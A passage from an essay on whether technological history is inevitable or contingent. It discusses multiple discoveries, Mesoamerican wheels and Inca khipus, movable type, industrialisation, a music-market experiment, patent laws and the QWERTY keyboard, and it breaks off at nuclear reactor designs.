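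Clancy concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are fairly robust to the loss of their discoverers, but that minor ones are not. If the yearly chance that somebody else makes a discovery is 2 to 3 per cent, the chance that nobody makes it within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, that falls to 12 per cent. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance nobody sees until after their discovery, since few people are looking for them.

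Potter is less worried about these because his list includes discoveries that became important only later, such as electrical induction, and the rate of multiples is still high. He calls this weak evidence, and it is probably weaker than he allows, because his list includes only inventions that somebody made. If people had overlooked something as important as induction, it would have no Wikipedia entry and could not lower his rate.

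Publication also lowers counts of independent invention, because most rivals stop or change direction once a result is public, and a count of finished duplicates leaves them out. Rediscovery is much more common where researchers don't read one another's work. *Re-inventing Willis* traces a small family of mathematical models through several sciences and finds that people rediscovered nearly all of them. One is the branching process, which describes how a family line grows or dies out when each member has a random number of children. Mathematicians worked it out in the 1840s, and people in other fields rediscovered it at least six times over the next century.

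Copying has the opposite effect, because it can make one invention look like two. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Potter tried to exclude cases like this and admits he has surely made some mistakes.

So 0.02 per cent and 55 per cent can both be right. Potter's figure is more relevant to whether the modern world would have had electric light or stainless steel. The lower figures are better evidence about ordinary inventions, including any that might have become important if people had developed them further.

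### How many ideas nobody finds

Multiples don't show that people find nearly everything there is to find, though they are often taken as a sign of it. A simple model illustrates why. Suppose 1,000 researchers each hit on one of 1,000 ideas at random, without knowing what the others are doing. The chance that one researcher misses a particular idea is 0.999, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

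The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, independent events occur. If ideas have λ discoverers on average, the chance that exactly *k* people find a given idea is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. Here λ is 1, so about 37 per cent of ideas have no discoverer, 37 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have two or more.

A historian in this world would see only the 632 ideas that somebody had found, because the other 368 would have left no trace. Of the ideas found, 264 (42 per cent) would be multiples, so the historian might wrongly conclude that discovery was inevitable.

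Potter's rate of 38 per cent is close to this. If his inventions followed the same model, they would have had about 0.9 inventors each on average, and about 41 per cent of comparable inventions would have had none. A rate of 3 per cent, like the one for scientific papers, would imply that people had missed about 94 per cent of the ideas. That figure is surely too high, because publication stops many duplicates from appearing, but it shows that a low rate of multiples does little to rule out missed ideas.

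People can still find a missed idea later. If three times as many researchers searched, each idea would have three discoverers on average and only 5 per cent would remain unfound. Clancy cautions that the chance of finding an idea could rise as people fill in the knowledge around it, or fall as they move on to other subjects. An analysis quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily identified 30 inventions that appeared more than a century after they became possible. All but one date from before 1900, which suggests that inventors have become quicker to spot opportunities, though the list cannot include opportunities that nobody has noticed yet.

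The model also assumes that every idea is equally easy to find, which is false. The table below compares the model with a version that has the same overall average of one discoverer per idea, but in which 100 ideas are easy, with an average of 5.5 discoverers each, and 900 are hard, with an average of 0.5 each.

| People who find the idea | 1,000 equally easy ideas | 100 easy and 900 hard ideas |
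|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 368 | 546 |
| One | 368 | 275 |
| Two | 184 | 74 |
| Three or four | 77 | 40 |
| Five or more | 4 | 64 |

The second version has far more ideas with many discoverers than the simple model allows, and also more ideas that nobody finds. Almost all the ideas nobody finds are hard ones, since the chance of everybody missing an easy idea is less than half a per cent.

The real record seems to have a long tail as well. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for multiples in a database of more than 40 million journal articles, using the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 30 cite only the references. The score is (60 − 10) / 100, or 0.5. Li, Lin and Wu argue that a paper with a high score has usually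 replaced its most-cited reference as an answer to the same problem. If two papers replace the same reference, they count as a multiple.

Li and colleagues applied this to 12,564 highly cited papers with high scores. The resulting multiples did not fit a Poisson distribution, because too many had a large number of members. They found the same long tail in Merton's list, Simonton's list and the protein data. They conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong, but that he was right that breakthroughs are inevitable.

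The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. A long tail would appear if a few discoveries were nearly certain and many others were easy to miss. It could also appear if researchers were not working independently, with one result drawing others to the same problem. In one of their own examples, they credit Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling with proposing the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, who had seen Franklin's X-ray evidence before they finished their model.

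The disruption index can also miss obvious multiples. In November 1974 two teams of physicists announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in papers that cited each other. Any later paper that cited both was therefore citing each one along with one of its references, which lowers a paper's disruption score. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, calculated that this reduced one paper's score from 0.80 to −0.64 and the other's from 0.085 to −0.11. Li and his co-authors used only papers scoring above 0.2, so neither would have qualified.

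Kim and her co-authors built an alternative that represents each paper by the later research that grows out of it, and then looked for pairs of papers from the same year whose later research was nearly identical. In physics this produced 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked 80 of the most highly cited papers and found that 34 belonged to independent discoveries, which the authors often acknowledged in the text. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers. The method seems to find good candidates, but someone still has to read the papers to identify the independent discoveries.

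### What the inventors had in common

Even a perfect count of independent inventions would not establish determinism, because inventors working separately can build on the same earlier work. Bell and Gray had both been working on the telegraph. Hall and Héroult both depended on the dynamo, which had made strong electric currents affordable. Whittle and von Ohain could draw on much the same research into turbines and flight. When people who know the same things take the same next step, the step was probably a likely one for anybody in their position, but it doesn't follow that somebody was bound to end up in that position.

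Merton himself made this kind of conditional claim, writing that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Someone who thinks history is highly contingent, as Mokyr does, could accept that claim and still deny that the knowledge had to accumulate.

The determinist can reply that the earlier steps were multiples too. Ogburn and Thomas list four inventors or partnerships for the telegraph that Bell and Gray started from, and six claimants for the dynamo that Hall and Héroult needed. Anyone looking for the accident on which everything depended has to keep going further back, and keeps finding several people working on the same thing. On this view, if one of them had failed, another would have taken the step a little later.

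The strength of this reply depends on what happens when everybody misses a step. If a technology requires twenty steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of happening on time, the chance that all twenty do is only 36 per cent. If a missed step only causes a delay, the technology still arrives, but if people pursue something else and stop looking, it may not arrive. Counts of multiples cannot distinguish these cases because they include only the steps that people took.

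Some evidence suggests that researchers who lose contact with each other begin to work on different subjects. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and scientists from the two sides largely stopped speaking at the same international conferences. The share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' papers grew less alike in subject with each year of the war. The work of Soviet and American mathematicians diverged for much longer. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

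These groups were studying different things, but they may still have been able to reach the same results eventually. They had also shared several centuries of science before they separated.

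## Comparisons of societies that developed apart

War and politics kept those scientists apart for years or decades, but the peoples of the Americas and Eurasia were apart for more than ten thousand years. People reached the Americas from Asia during the last ice age, when the sea was lower and dry land joined Siberia to Alaska. The sea then rose, and the two sides had little contact until 1492, apart from brief episodes such as a Norse settlement in Newfoundland around 1000. The first Americans left Asia before anybody farmed, so they could not have brought farming, cities or kings, but their descendants had all three when the Spanish arrived.

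### Farms, records and calendars

Farming is the clearest example of convergence. In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly reports a consensus that people invented agriculture six times. The geographer Neil Roberts found that farming based on wheat, rice and maize began in different places, and that crops and livestock rarely moved between continents until the last 500 years. The American farmers who domesticated maize did so without copying wheat farmers elsewhere.

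Farming began in all of these places within roughly the last 12,000 years, although modern humans have existed for far longer. The most likely reason is that the climate became warmer and steadier after the ice age. If so, farming may have been close to inevitable once the climate changed, but that change was an outside event that affected every continent at once.

People also invented writing independently three or four times, according to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, an essay by Étienne Fortier-Dubois about his attempt to chart every major invention. Mesoamericans, the peoples of what is now Mexico and northern Central America, wrote in glyphs, and the Aztecs had books of paper and deerskin. The Incas governed a large Andean empire without writing. Their officials kept records of population, production and tribute on khipus, sets of coloured cords whose knots encoded the information,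 according to Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*. The Inca case suggests that an empire doesn't need writing, though it probably does need some way of keeping records.

The Mesoamerican calendar combined a 365-day solar year, which anyone who tracks the seasons for long enough will arrive at, with a 260-day cycle that careful observers elsewhere probably would not. The 260-day cycle was made by combining 13 and 20, numbers that were sacred in the region. The two cycles line up again after 18,980 days, or 52 years, and Mesoamericans treated that period as a larger unit of time. Eurasian astronomers observed the same sun but never adopted the 260-day cycle.

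Physics can also determine small details. People in the Americas and in Southeast Asia both hunted with blowguns, and Kelly thinks the two groups invented them separately. A longer tube shoots straighter but wobbles more. Hunters in both places dealt with the wobble by holding the tube with both hands near the mouth, moving the far end in small circles, and blowing as it crossed the target.

### Did inventions come in the same order?

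Kelly makes the stronger claim that technologies appeared in much the same order on every continent. He used a catalogue by the archaeologist John Troeng of 53 prehistoric innovations, each of which Troeng thought had arisen independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas had 22 of them too. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions, and 0.85 when he added the Americas, where 1 would mean identical orders. He and the librarian Michele McGinnis then compared 83 later inventions, such as the loom and the sundial, and again found similar sequences.

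These correlations could be high even if inventions followed only a rough order. Suppose 52 inventions fall into four eras of 13 each. The eras always come in the same order, but within each era the inventions appear in a random order in each region. If the correlation compares ranks, two regions will still score about 0.94 on average, because inventions from earlier eras always come before those from later ones. With three eras, the average is 0.89. Kelly's results therefore show that people everywhere made stone flakes long before figurines, but not that the order was fixed in any detail.

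Some of that order could hardly have been different, since nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade. Kelly finds other parts more surprising, and says that metalwork always follows pottery although it doesn't have to. If hammering counts as metalwork, that claim is wrong, because people around the Great Lakes of North America were hammering natural copper into tools thousands of years before they made pots.

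The regions were also less separate than the calculation requires. Africa, Europe and Asia are joined by land, so an invention could spread slowly from one to another. People in southern Africa were using the bow around 70,000 years ago, and it appeared much later in Europe and later still in the Americas, which looks more like spread than repeated invention. The first Americans must have arrived with fire, stone blades and sewn clothing, so some of Troeng's 22 shared innovations were probably brought to the Americas rather than invented there. His catalogue has the same selection bias as the lists of multiples, since it includes only innovations that appeared in at least three regions.

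Farming, writing and cities are better evidence for Kelly's view than his correlations are, because they began after the societies had separated. They support a rough sequence from farming to towns to states that keep records. They don't show whether societies also develop the same machines, and the most famous difference is in their use of the wheel.

### Wheels without carts

Mesoamericans made small clay animals with wheels in place of feet. Cabinet's *Wheeled Animal Effigies in Mesoamerica* (2013) recounts how finds around Veracruz, on Mexico's Gulf coast, challenged archaeologists' long-held assumption in the 1940s that Mesoamericans had no carts because nobody there had thought of the wheel. Ekholm's *Wheeled Toys in Mexico* (1946) brought together all the examples then known. Archaeologists now have dozens, dating from about AD 400 onwards, according to *Wheeled Vehicles in the Chinese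 Bronze Age (c. 2000-741 b.c.)*.

Bowers Museum's *Wheeled Jaguar Effigy, Veracruz, Mexico* describes a wheeled figure of a jaguar, about 12 centimetres long and made between 550 and 800. Its original axles were probably wooden and have rotted away. It may not have been a toy, because archaeologists have found similar figures buried in groups to honour the building of mounds. People had stopped making the figures by the time of the Spanish conquest, so the Aztecs of 1519 may not have known about wheels.

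Mesoamericans moved goods by canoe and on people's backs. Infobae's *Mexico Tenochtitlan what were the means of transport used by the Mexicas* (2022) reports that porters, called *tlamemes*, carried about 23 kilograms for 21 to 28 kilometres, hung from a strap across the forehead. Some trained from the age of five. Relays of porters took heavy loads over longer distances. The anthropologist Ross Hassig judged them at least as fast as draft animals with carts, though they carried less.

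The usual explanation for the missing carts is that there was nothing to pull them. The largest domesticated animals in Mesoamerica were small dogs and turkeys. Mountains, swamps and tropical forest would also have made carts hard to use. People in the Andes had llamas, which carried loads, but the roads climbed steeply and crossed gorges on bridges woven from plant fibre.

Neither explanation accounts for the lack of handcarts and wheelbarrows. A person can pull a small cart, and Princeton University's *A Brief History of Human Powered Transportation* notes that people could also have pulled Europe's early two-wheeled carts, although oxen probably did. Some of Mesoamerica was not steep. Teotihuacán stood on a plain, and its builders moved huge amounts of earth and stone. Vasiloudis (2024) thinks in *The Aztec Paradox* that the cart was only one more step away.

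That step may have been harder than it seems. Eurasians had wheeled vehicles by about 3500 BC, but the first good evidence of wheelbarrows is from China around two thousand years ago, though a Greek building inventory may mention one somewhat earlier. Europeans did not use them widely until the Middle Ages. If people surrounded by carts took more than three thousand years to make a wheelbarrow, it is less strange that people whose only wheeled objects were clay figurines never did. The long delay in Eurasia is also evidence against the view that useful inventions follow promptly once their ingredients exist.

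People in the Middle East had wheels, oxen and plenty of flat ground, and still gave up carts. According to Columbia News' *Professor’s Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*, the historian Richard Bulliet found that wheels disappeared from the region between about AD 200 and 500 and did not return to most of it until after 1800. Camels were stronger than oxen and fed themselves on desert plants, so carrying goods by camel was cheaper. In *The Wheel*, Bulliet adds that many societies learned of wheeled vehicles and chose not to use them, partly because rain turned roads to mud.

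In Mexico, too, porters remained in use after the alternatives arrived. *Una conquista hecha a lomo de humano, los cargadores indígenas* (Navarrete, 2019) describes how a defeated ruler gave the Spanish expedition porters in March 1519 and another ruler supplied more a few months later. The carrier networks kept operating under Spanish rule, according to *Tamemes*, a Texas Christian University exhibit.

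The wheel is therefore good evidence that two societies can have the same idea and build very different transport systems, but weaker evidence that Mesoamericans could easily have chosen otherwise. Much of the difference seems to come from which large animals lived where, which nobody chose. Animals and terrain don't explain why Mesoamericans lacked handcarts, but that absence has a parallel in Eurasia.

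### Movable type in China and Europe

Printers in both China and Europe used movable type, but it became the standard way to print much sooner in Europe. In the 1040s the Chinese printer Bi Sheng made reusable characters out of baked clay. Korean printers were casting metal type before Johannes Gutenberg started printing with metal type in Germany around 1450. By 1500 printers were using movable type in towns all over Europe, while most Chinese printers went on carving whole pages into wooden blocks until the nineteenth century.

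The common explanation for why European printers used movable type and Chinese printers mostly carved woodblocks is that Europeans needed only a few dozen different letters, while the Chinese needed thousands of characters, many of them rarely. Carving a page was often cheaper in China, and the printer could keep the block and print more copies as needed. On this account, both groups chose sensibly, and the difference goes back to scripts adopted many centuries before printing. Believers in path dependence look for early accidents of this kind.

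Korea's history suggests that the script does not fully explain why printing developed differently in Europe. In the 1440s King Sejong introduced an alphabet of 28 letters, when his government already printed with metal type. Korea then had both of the supposed causes of the difference, but educated Koreans continued to write mainly in Chinese characters, and the state did much of the printing in small runs. Europe, by contrast, had many competing commercial printers who needed to sell books.

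China and Europe did not develop in isolation from each other. Gutenberg printed on paper, a Chinese invention that had reached Europe through the Islamic world, and historians don't know whether he had heard of Asian printing. We can therefore learn more from the comparison about why people adopt a technology than about whether they would invent it. Even the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, whom Kelly quotes in support of inevitability, denied that type printing was always destined to appear in Germany in about 1450. He meant only that it could appear once the conditions were in place.

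### One industrial revolution

Farming began independently several times, but sustained industrial growth began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Every other country that industrialised could copy British machines or later ones derived from them. Industrialisation is the most important case for anyone who thinks history is contingent, because the modern world depends on it.

Britain's lead was not obvious long beforehand. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Joel Mokyr* (2026), Mokyr sees no very large difference between Europe and China around the year 800 and dates the start of their divergence to the Middle Ages. The economic historian Robert Allen, quoted in Mäkelä (2026), holds that the only path to the twentieth century ran through northern Britain. DeLong, in *Patricia Crone on the Agrarian Landlord-Dominated Gunpowder-Empire*, takes from the historian Patricia Crone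 the view that human societies normally end up as farming empires run by landlords, and that only extraordinary accidents take them any further.

The fact that industrialization began in only one place doesn't show that it was unlikely, because the first industrial country interfered with all the others. World History Commons describes how the weapons, railways and factories that Westerners brought changed the societies they reached. After that, nobody could observe what China or India would have done if left alone.

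Suppose four regions are each certain to industrialise eventually, after an average wait of 1,000 years, and that once one does, its machines take 100 years to reach the other three. The chance that none of the three starts independently during those 100 years is e^(−0.3), or about 74 per cent. So even if industrialisation were inevitable everywhere, about three in four histories would contain only one industrial revolution. If the average wait were a million years, nearly all histories would. Observing only one industrial revolution therefore barely helps to distinguish between these two cases.

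Several large, rich and inventive societies went for many centuries without industrialising. Even if industrialisation was inevitable, it could take a very long time.

### Which societies count as evidence

People who believe technology follows a fixed course often dismiss cases like the Mesoamerican wheel as curiosities. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected such cases and defended their use. His examples in *No True Scotland* (2026) include the stick charts that helped Pacific islanders memorise sea routes; Cahokia, a powerful North American society with a complex hierarchy and no writing; and the Khitan, a people of northeast Asia who ran two systems of government side by side.

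Maas lists three objections to such cases: that the technologies were frivolous, that local materials or needs fully explain them, and that they were obviously dead ends. He rejects all three as general dismissals. Transport and record-keeping are not frivolous, and the khipu is hard to call a dead end because conquest cut short its development. The objection about local conditions is stronger, as the lack of draft animals illustrates. But if a technology depends on local animals, not every society was bound to adopt it. The objection does show that people can't use every contingency to steer technology, since Aztec rulers, for example, could not have chosen to have oxen.

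A determinist can also say that these societies were not truly technological civilisations. Maas compares this to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation about Scots by declaring that any exception isn't a real Scot. He considers five possible definitions and finds that each fails. Defining a civilisation by familiar features, such as stone monuments and roads, makes it circular to claim that all civilisations converged on them. Requiring great art that lasts favours people who built in stone. A moral test would exclude oppressive societies, even though their inventions worked. A resilience test also fails, because states with advanced technology sometimes fell to neighbours without it.

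The definition he takes most seriously counts a society as a civilisation only if its technology helped lead to the industrial revolution. He replies that historians disagree about what the revolution required. If cheap coal was decisive, little besides mining and geography matters. If it was the printing press, what matters is the history of printing and of whatever printing needed. If it was a culture that valued improvement, earlier choices of technology may hardly have mattered. Most farming empires never industrialised either, so the test would exclude many societies that people usually call civilisations.

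Maas is right that no definition justifies excluding the awkward cases. That doesn't settle how much weight they deserve, and he accepts that recent societies more like our own can teach us more. His arguments also don't apply to a determinist such as Heilbroner, whose claim covered only capitalism and so didn't require premodern societies to converge. Maas also gathered his evidence selectively, looking for surprising divergences much as Kelly's catalogue gathered convergences. Maas's own rule, that researchers should include both kinds of case and weigh each on its merits, would produce a better sample than either of them used.

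### What has rotted away

A comparison can go wrong because one society's technology has vanished. Maas gives the example of wooden towers, perhaps 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushan built near modern Peshawar in the second century. Lightning burned them down. In 1541 and 1542 a Spanish priest travelling down the Amazon recorded wooden cities stretching for miles. Disease may then have killed as many as 95 per cent of the people, so later Europeans found nothing like these cities. Readers dismissed the priest's account until archaeologists began finding traces of large settlements and roads.

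Any wooden carts in Mesoamerica would have rotted, but the lack of remains is less of a worry here because the Spaniards who arrived in 1519 saw the country in working order and were given porters rather than carts. Their accounts can't cover the earlier centuries, when people were making the wheeled clay animals.

Maas's other essay, *Technically Lost*, covers inventions that people had and then lost, often for centuries. Indigenous Australians had no bows when Europeans arrived, even though bows may be older than the settlement of Australia, and some Polynesians gave up pottery and ocean-going canoes. Printers in the medieval Middle East used cast tin plates from the ninth century to the fourteenth, an industry so thoroughly forgotten that historians rediscovered it only recently.

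Yet when Maas looked for technologies that people have lost for good and never matched, he was left with only one, an electronic music machine called the Electronium. This gives some support to convergence, since it suggests that people usually rediscover a useful technique or find another that does the same job. But his search can't cover everything, because nobody can list an invention that left no trace. Maas allows for these with a category he calls "dark matter".

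### Delayed or different

The hardest problem is deciding when a difference between societies counts against determinism. *Lecture 18*, from a course on the history of science, puts the civilisations of the Americas some 1,500 years behind those of Asia and Europe, and attributes the gap to isolation rather than any lack of ability. Isolation probably did slow them down, since a society with fewer neighbours has fewer people to learn from. But calling them "behind" assumes that they were following the same sequence of development, and it is not obvious that the Incas, for example, would have replaced khipus (the knotted cords they used to keep records) with paper if they had had another 1,500 years.

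The claim that technology follows a fixed course can't be tested if every missing technology counts as late. Mesoamericans went about 1,100 years from their first known wheeled figures to the Spanish conquest without building a cart, and a determinist can always say that they needed longer. To be testable, the claim needs a time limit and a list of conditions, such as "within a thousand years, among people who have draft animals and level roads". The Middle East met those conditions and abandoned the cart anyway, so that version is false. A version that adds "unless something cheaper is available" fits this case, but it predicts much less.

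People who favour contingency can likewise protect their view by describing technologies so precisely that no two societies ever share one. For example, Maya glyphs and Egyptian hieroglyphs are different scripts, but both are clearly writing.

There are very few cases to compare. The Andes and Mesoamerica developed largely apart, so together with Afro-Eurasia they give perhaps three major centres instead of two, although maize had spread from Mesoamerica to the Andes. Afro-Eurasia also had far more people than the Americas and more animals suitable for domestication, so differences between them have several possible causes, and researchers can't vary these one at a time.

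## Experiments and histories of competing designs

Researchers can rerun a small piece of history and change one thing at a time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by almost unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Over five months, 14,341 people took part, most of them young Americans.

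The site randomly gave one visitor in five a list with only the names of the bands and songs. It sent each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 visitors and the same songs, which all started with zero downloads.

The team ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a random order with the download counts beside them, and people had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the song that was most popular at the time. In the second, the most popular songs were at the top of the list, and the chance rose to almost 50 per cent.

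The more people followed one another, the more unequal the downloads became. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality on a scale from 0, if every song has the same number of downloads, to nearly 1, if a single song has them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first version and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. The hits also differed between worlds. The average gap between a song's market share in one world and its share in another was about 50 per cent larger in the second version, although that increase narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In both versions the gap was larger than the one between two random halves of the visitors who saw no counts, so differences in taste did not fully explain it.

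Duncan Watts later gave an example in the *New York Times*. The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among visitors who couldn't see the counts. It came first in one world and 40th in another.

Luck affected a song's success only within limits. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who saw no counts. They found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. According to Watts, a song in the top five for quality had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five.

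"Quality" here means what one particular audience liked. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the second version with 2,930 people who were older and less often American. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but it came fifth in one of the new worlds and sixth in the other. The new visitors also listened to about twice as many songs each, and their two worlds differed less than the earlier ones had. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unheard. Two worlds are a small sample, but it makes sense that accidents would matter less when people try more of the options.

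*Leading the Herd Astray* deceived some of its 12,207 participants by showing them a list of songs with the true popularity ranking reversed. Most songs that looked popular became popular, but the very best songs eventually recovered. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt describes how this can happen. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, their choices give others a reason to do the same, and a good option can recover even when only a small minority had chosen it.

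Early leads should last longer for many machines than for songs. A telephone is useless to someone whose friends don't have one, and an engine may improve as its makers gain experience, but a song doesn't get better when more people download it. On the other hand, an inferior machine may be easier to replace, because people can measure how much fuel an engine burns, and a factory owner who bought the wrong one has a strong reason to find out. Listeners have no comparable way to prove that one song is better than another. The experiment also began with 48 finished songs, so it can only show which designs people adopt, not which ones they would invent.

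### Wars, laws and the direction of invention

Nobody can randomly assign inventors to different histories, but wars and laws sometimes change the incentives of one group of inventors while leaving those of others largely unchanged. The American Civil War did this in the British cotton industry. In 1860 Britain got 77 per cent of its cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. When the war began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, and British mills had to use far more Indian cotton. It was dirtier than American cotton, with shorter fibres and small seeds that were hard to remove.

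Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, examined how this affected British patents for preparing and spinning fibre. He divided them into 22 kinds and singled out the three that dealt with the worst problems of Indian cotton. These were gins, which remove seeds; machines that open up and clean the compressed cotton; and devices for removing dirt during carding, which combs the fibres. Their share of the patents rose from 4–6 per cent before the war to above 15 per cent during it. After allowing for changes in the other 19 kinds, Hanlon estimated that the war roughly tripled the number of patents in these three. As a check, he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three kinds, and almost none showed such a large increase.

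The new machines seem to have worked. Hanlon estimated that mills wasted about 22 per cent of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 16 to 18 per cent by 1866–68. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had apparently made no gins before the war, went through four designs in about four years. The price of Indian cotton fell relative to American cotton early in the war, as one would expect once it became the more plentiful of the two. It then recovered while Indian cotton was still unusually plentiful, presumably because mills could now make better use of it. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which were too minor to attract many inventors, had no such recovery.

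Within about a year, a war on another continent had changed what British engineers invented. By 1867, though, the three kinds of patent were back to 6 per cent. The machines still existed, but inventors had mostly returned to other problems.

The effects of a temporary push may have lasted longer in Spain. *Imperial Threads* describes how a trade agreement in 1882 and higher tariffs in 1891 gave Spanish cotton mills a captive market in the colonies. Cotton patents rose compared with patents for other fibres. Spain lost the colonies in 1898, but much of the extra invention came later, which fits the idea that inventors were building on what they had already learned. The effects might have lasted longer because the Spanish push itself was longer than the American war, but two cases are too few to know.

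Laws can also change the direction of invention. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, used the catalogues of two world fairs, held at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 and in Philadelphia in 1876. The catalogues include inventions that nobody patented. According to NBER's *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, only 11 per cent of the British exhibits in 1851 had patents. The catalogues also cover countries without a patent system: Switzerland at both fairs, Denmark in 1851 (its protection was so rudimentary that Moser counted it as none), and the Netherlands in 1876.

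These countries had plenty of inventions. Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million people to the Crystal Palace, more than any other country in the comparison except Belgium. But these countries exhibited different kinds of inventions from the others. The table gives Moser's estimates for northern European countries, adjusted for population and income.

| Share of a country's exhibits | No patent laws | Patent laws |
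|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments, 1851 | 28% | 8% |
| Scientific instruments, 1876 | 19% | 6% |
| Food processing, 1851 | About 2% | About 4% |
| Food processing, 1876 | About 25% | Nearly 16% |

Moser's explanation is that inventors without patents worked in fields where they could keep their inventions secret. A rival could take a new loom apart and copy it, but instruments were harder to copy. Twelve experts at the Crystal Palace tried to reconstruct a Swiss inventor's watch springs and failed. Secrecy also worked for margarine. A French chemist told Dutch manufacturers how to make it, believing that his French patent protected him, and two Dutch firms began production in 1871. One of them later found a more palatable recipe and kept it secret, and the other still hadn't worked it out in 1905.

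Moser also points to the Netherlands, which abolished patents in 1869 for political reasons. Food processing rose from 11 per cent of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to about 36 per cent in 1876. But its share in countries with patents roughly quadrupled over the same period, which makes the Dutch rise less impressive. The Dutch increase was about twice as large in percentage points but slightly smaller in proportion. The result for instruments is stronger, although it depends on two countries at each fair, and the Swiss may have had other reasons to make watches. Moser replies that Switzerland became a leading centre of watchmaking only in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, so the skill was not simply inherited from long before.

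Clancy thinks that small replays of technological history show that path dependence is at least big enough to notice. These studies support him on the direction of invention, but they don't show that the world as a whole ended up with different machines. A Swiss factory owner could still buy a British loom, so a country could use machinery that its own inventors had neglected.

### The QWERTY keyboard

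On lasting effects, economists have mostly argued about individual designs, and about the QWERTY keyboard far more than any other. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY became the standard by an accident of timing. Several layouts were competing in the 1880s, when typists began learning to type by touch, and QWERTY had a small lead. Typing schools taught the layout that offices used, and offices bought machines that typists already knew, so the lead grew.

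David named three conditions that made QWERTY's lead permanent. The parts of the system had to match, since a typist's training is useful only on the layout they learned. Costs fell as more people used the same layout. The investment in training was also hard to reverse, because retraining a typist is much harder than rearranging the keys on a machine.

He also believed that the wrong keyboard had won. In the 1930s August Dvorak, an educational psychologist, patented a layout that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. A wartime US Navy study concluded that typists retrained on it would recover the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work, which, if true, meant that businesses were passing up large savings by not switching.

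Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. Dvorak was a naval officer during the war and seems to have been involved in the Navy's study, which measured the progress of its two groups of typists in different ways. In 1956 Earle Strong ran another test for the US government. His typists needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. He then gave further training to them and to a group who had stayed with QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved more. Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of bias too. Later ergonomic studies mostly found that the Dvorak keyboard had an advantage of a few per cent.

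Beginners should be the best test of a keyboard, because they have nothing to unlearn. Time magazine reported that children at the University of Chicago's elementary school learned to type twice as fast on Dvorak's keyboard, when only 1,000 of the machines had sold. That would be a large advantage, but the claim came from teachers who were trying out a new method and so were not the most neutral judges.

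Suppose Dvorak is 5 per cent faster and retraining takes 100 hours, about what Strong's typists needed. A typist would recover that time after about 2,100 hours of typing. Someone who types for four hours every working day would need about two years, which might be worth it, but someone who types for half an hour a day would need about seventeen. As *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* explains, people can sensibly stay with a worse technology when the gain from switching is smaller than the cost. Most computers now let users change the layout for free, yet hardly anyone does, so either the gain is small or habit is enough to keep people using QWERTY.

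In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), the critics accept that the past influences the future, since some things are durable, but they reject the stronger claim that markets get stuck with choices that are no longer appropriate. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that his critics had misunderstood what path dependence implies for policy.

Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case that QWERTY does typists little harm. But a design can be accidental without being bad. The standard French layout begins AZERTY, and the German one begins QWERTZ. French and German typists have the same kind of hands, and the differences between their languages explain only some of the changes to the layout. These neighbouring societies settled on different designs and have kept them for about a century, though the differences are small and all three layouts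 descend from the same American machine.

### Submarines and power stations

Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to carry heat away from the fuel. In a 1990 study, the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design became dominant because of its early use in submarines. A reactor costs billions of dollars, so buyers have more reason to compare designs carefully than typists have to compare keyboards.

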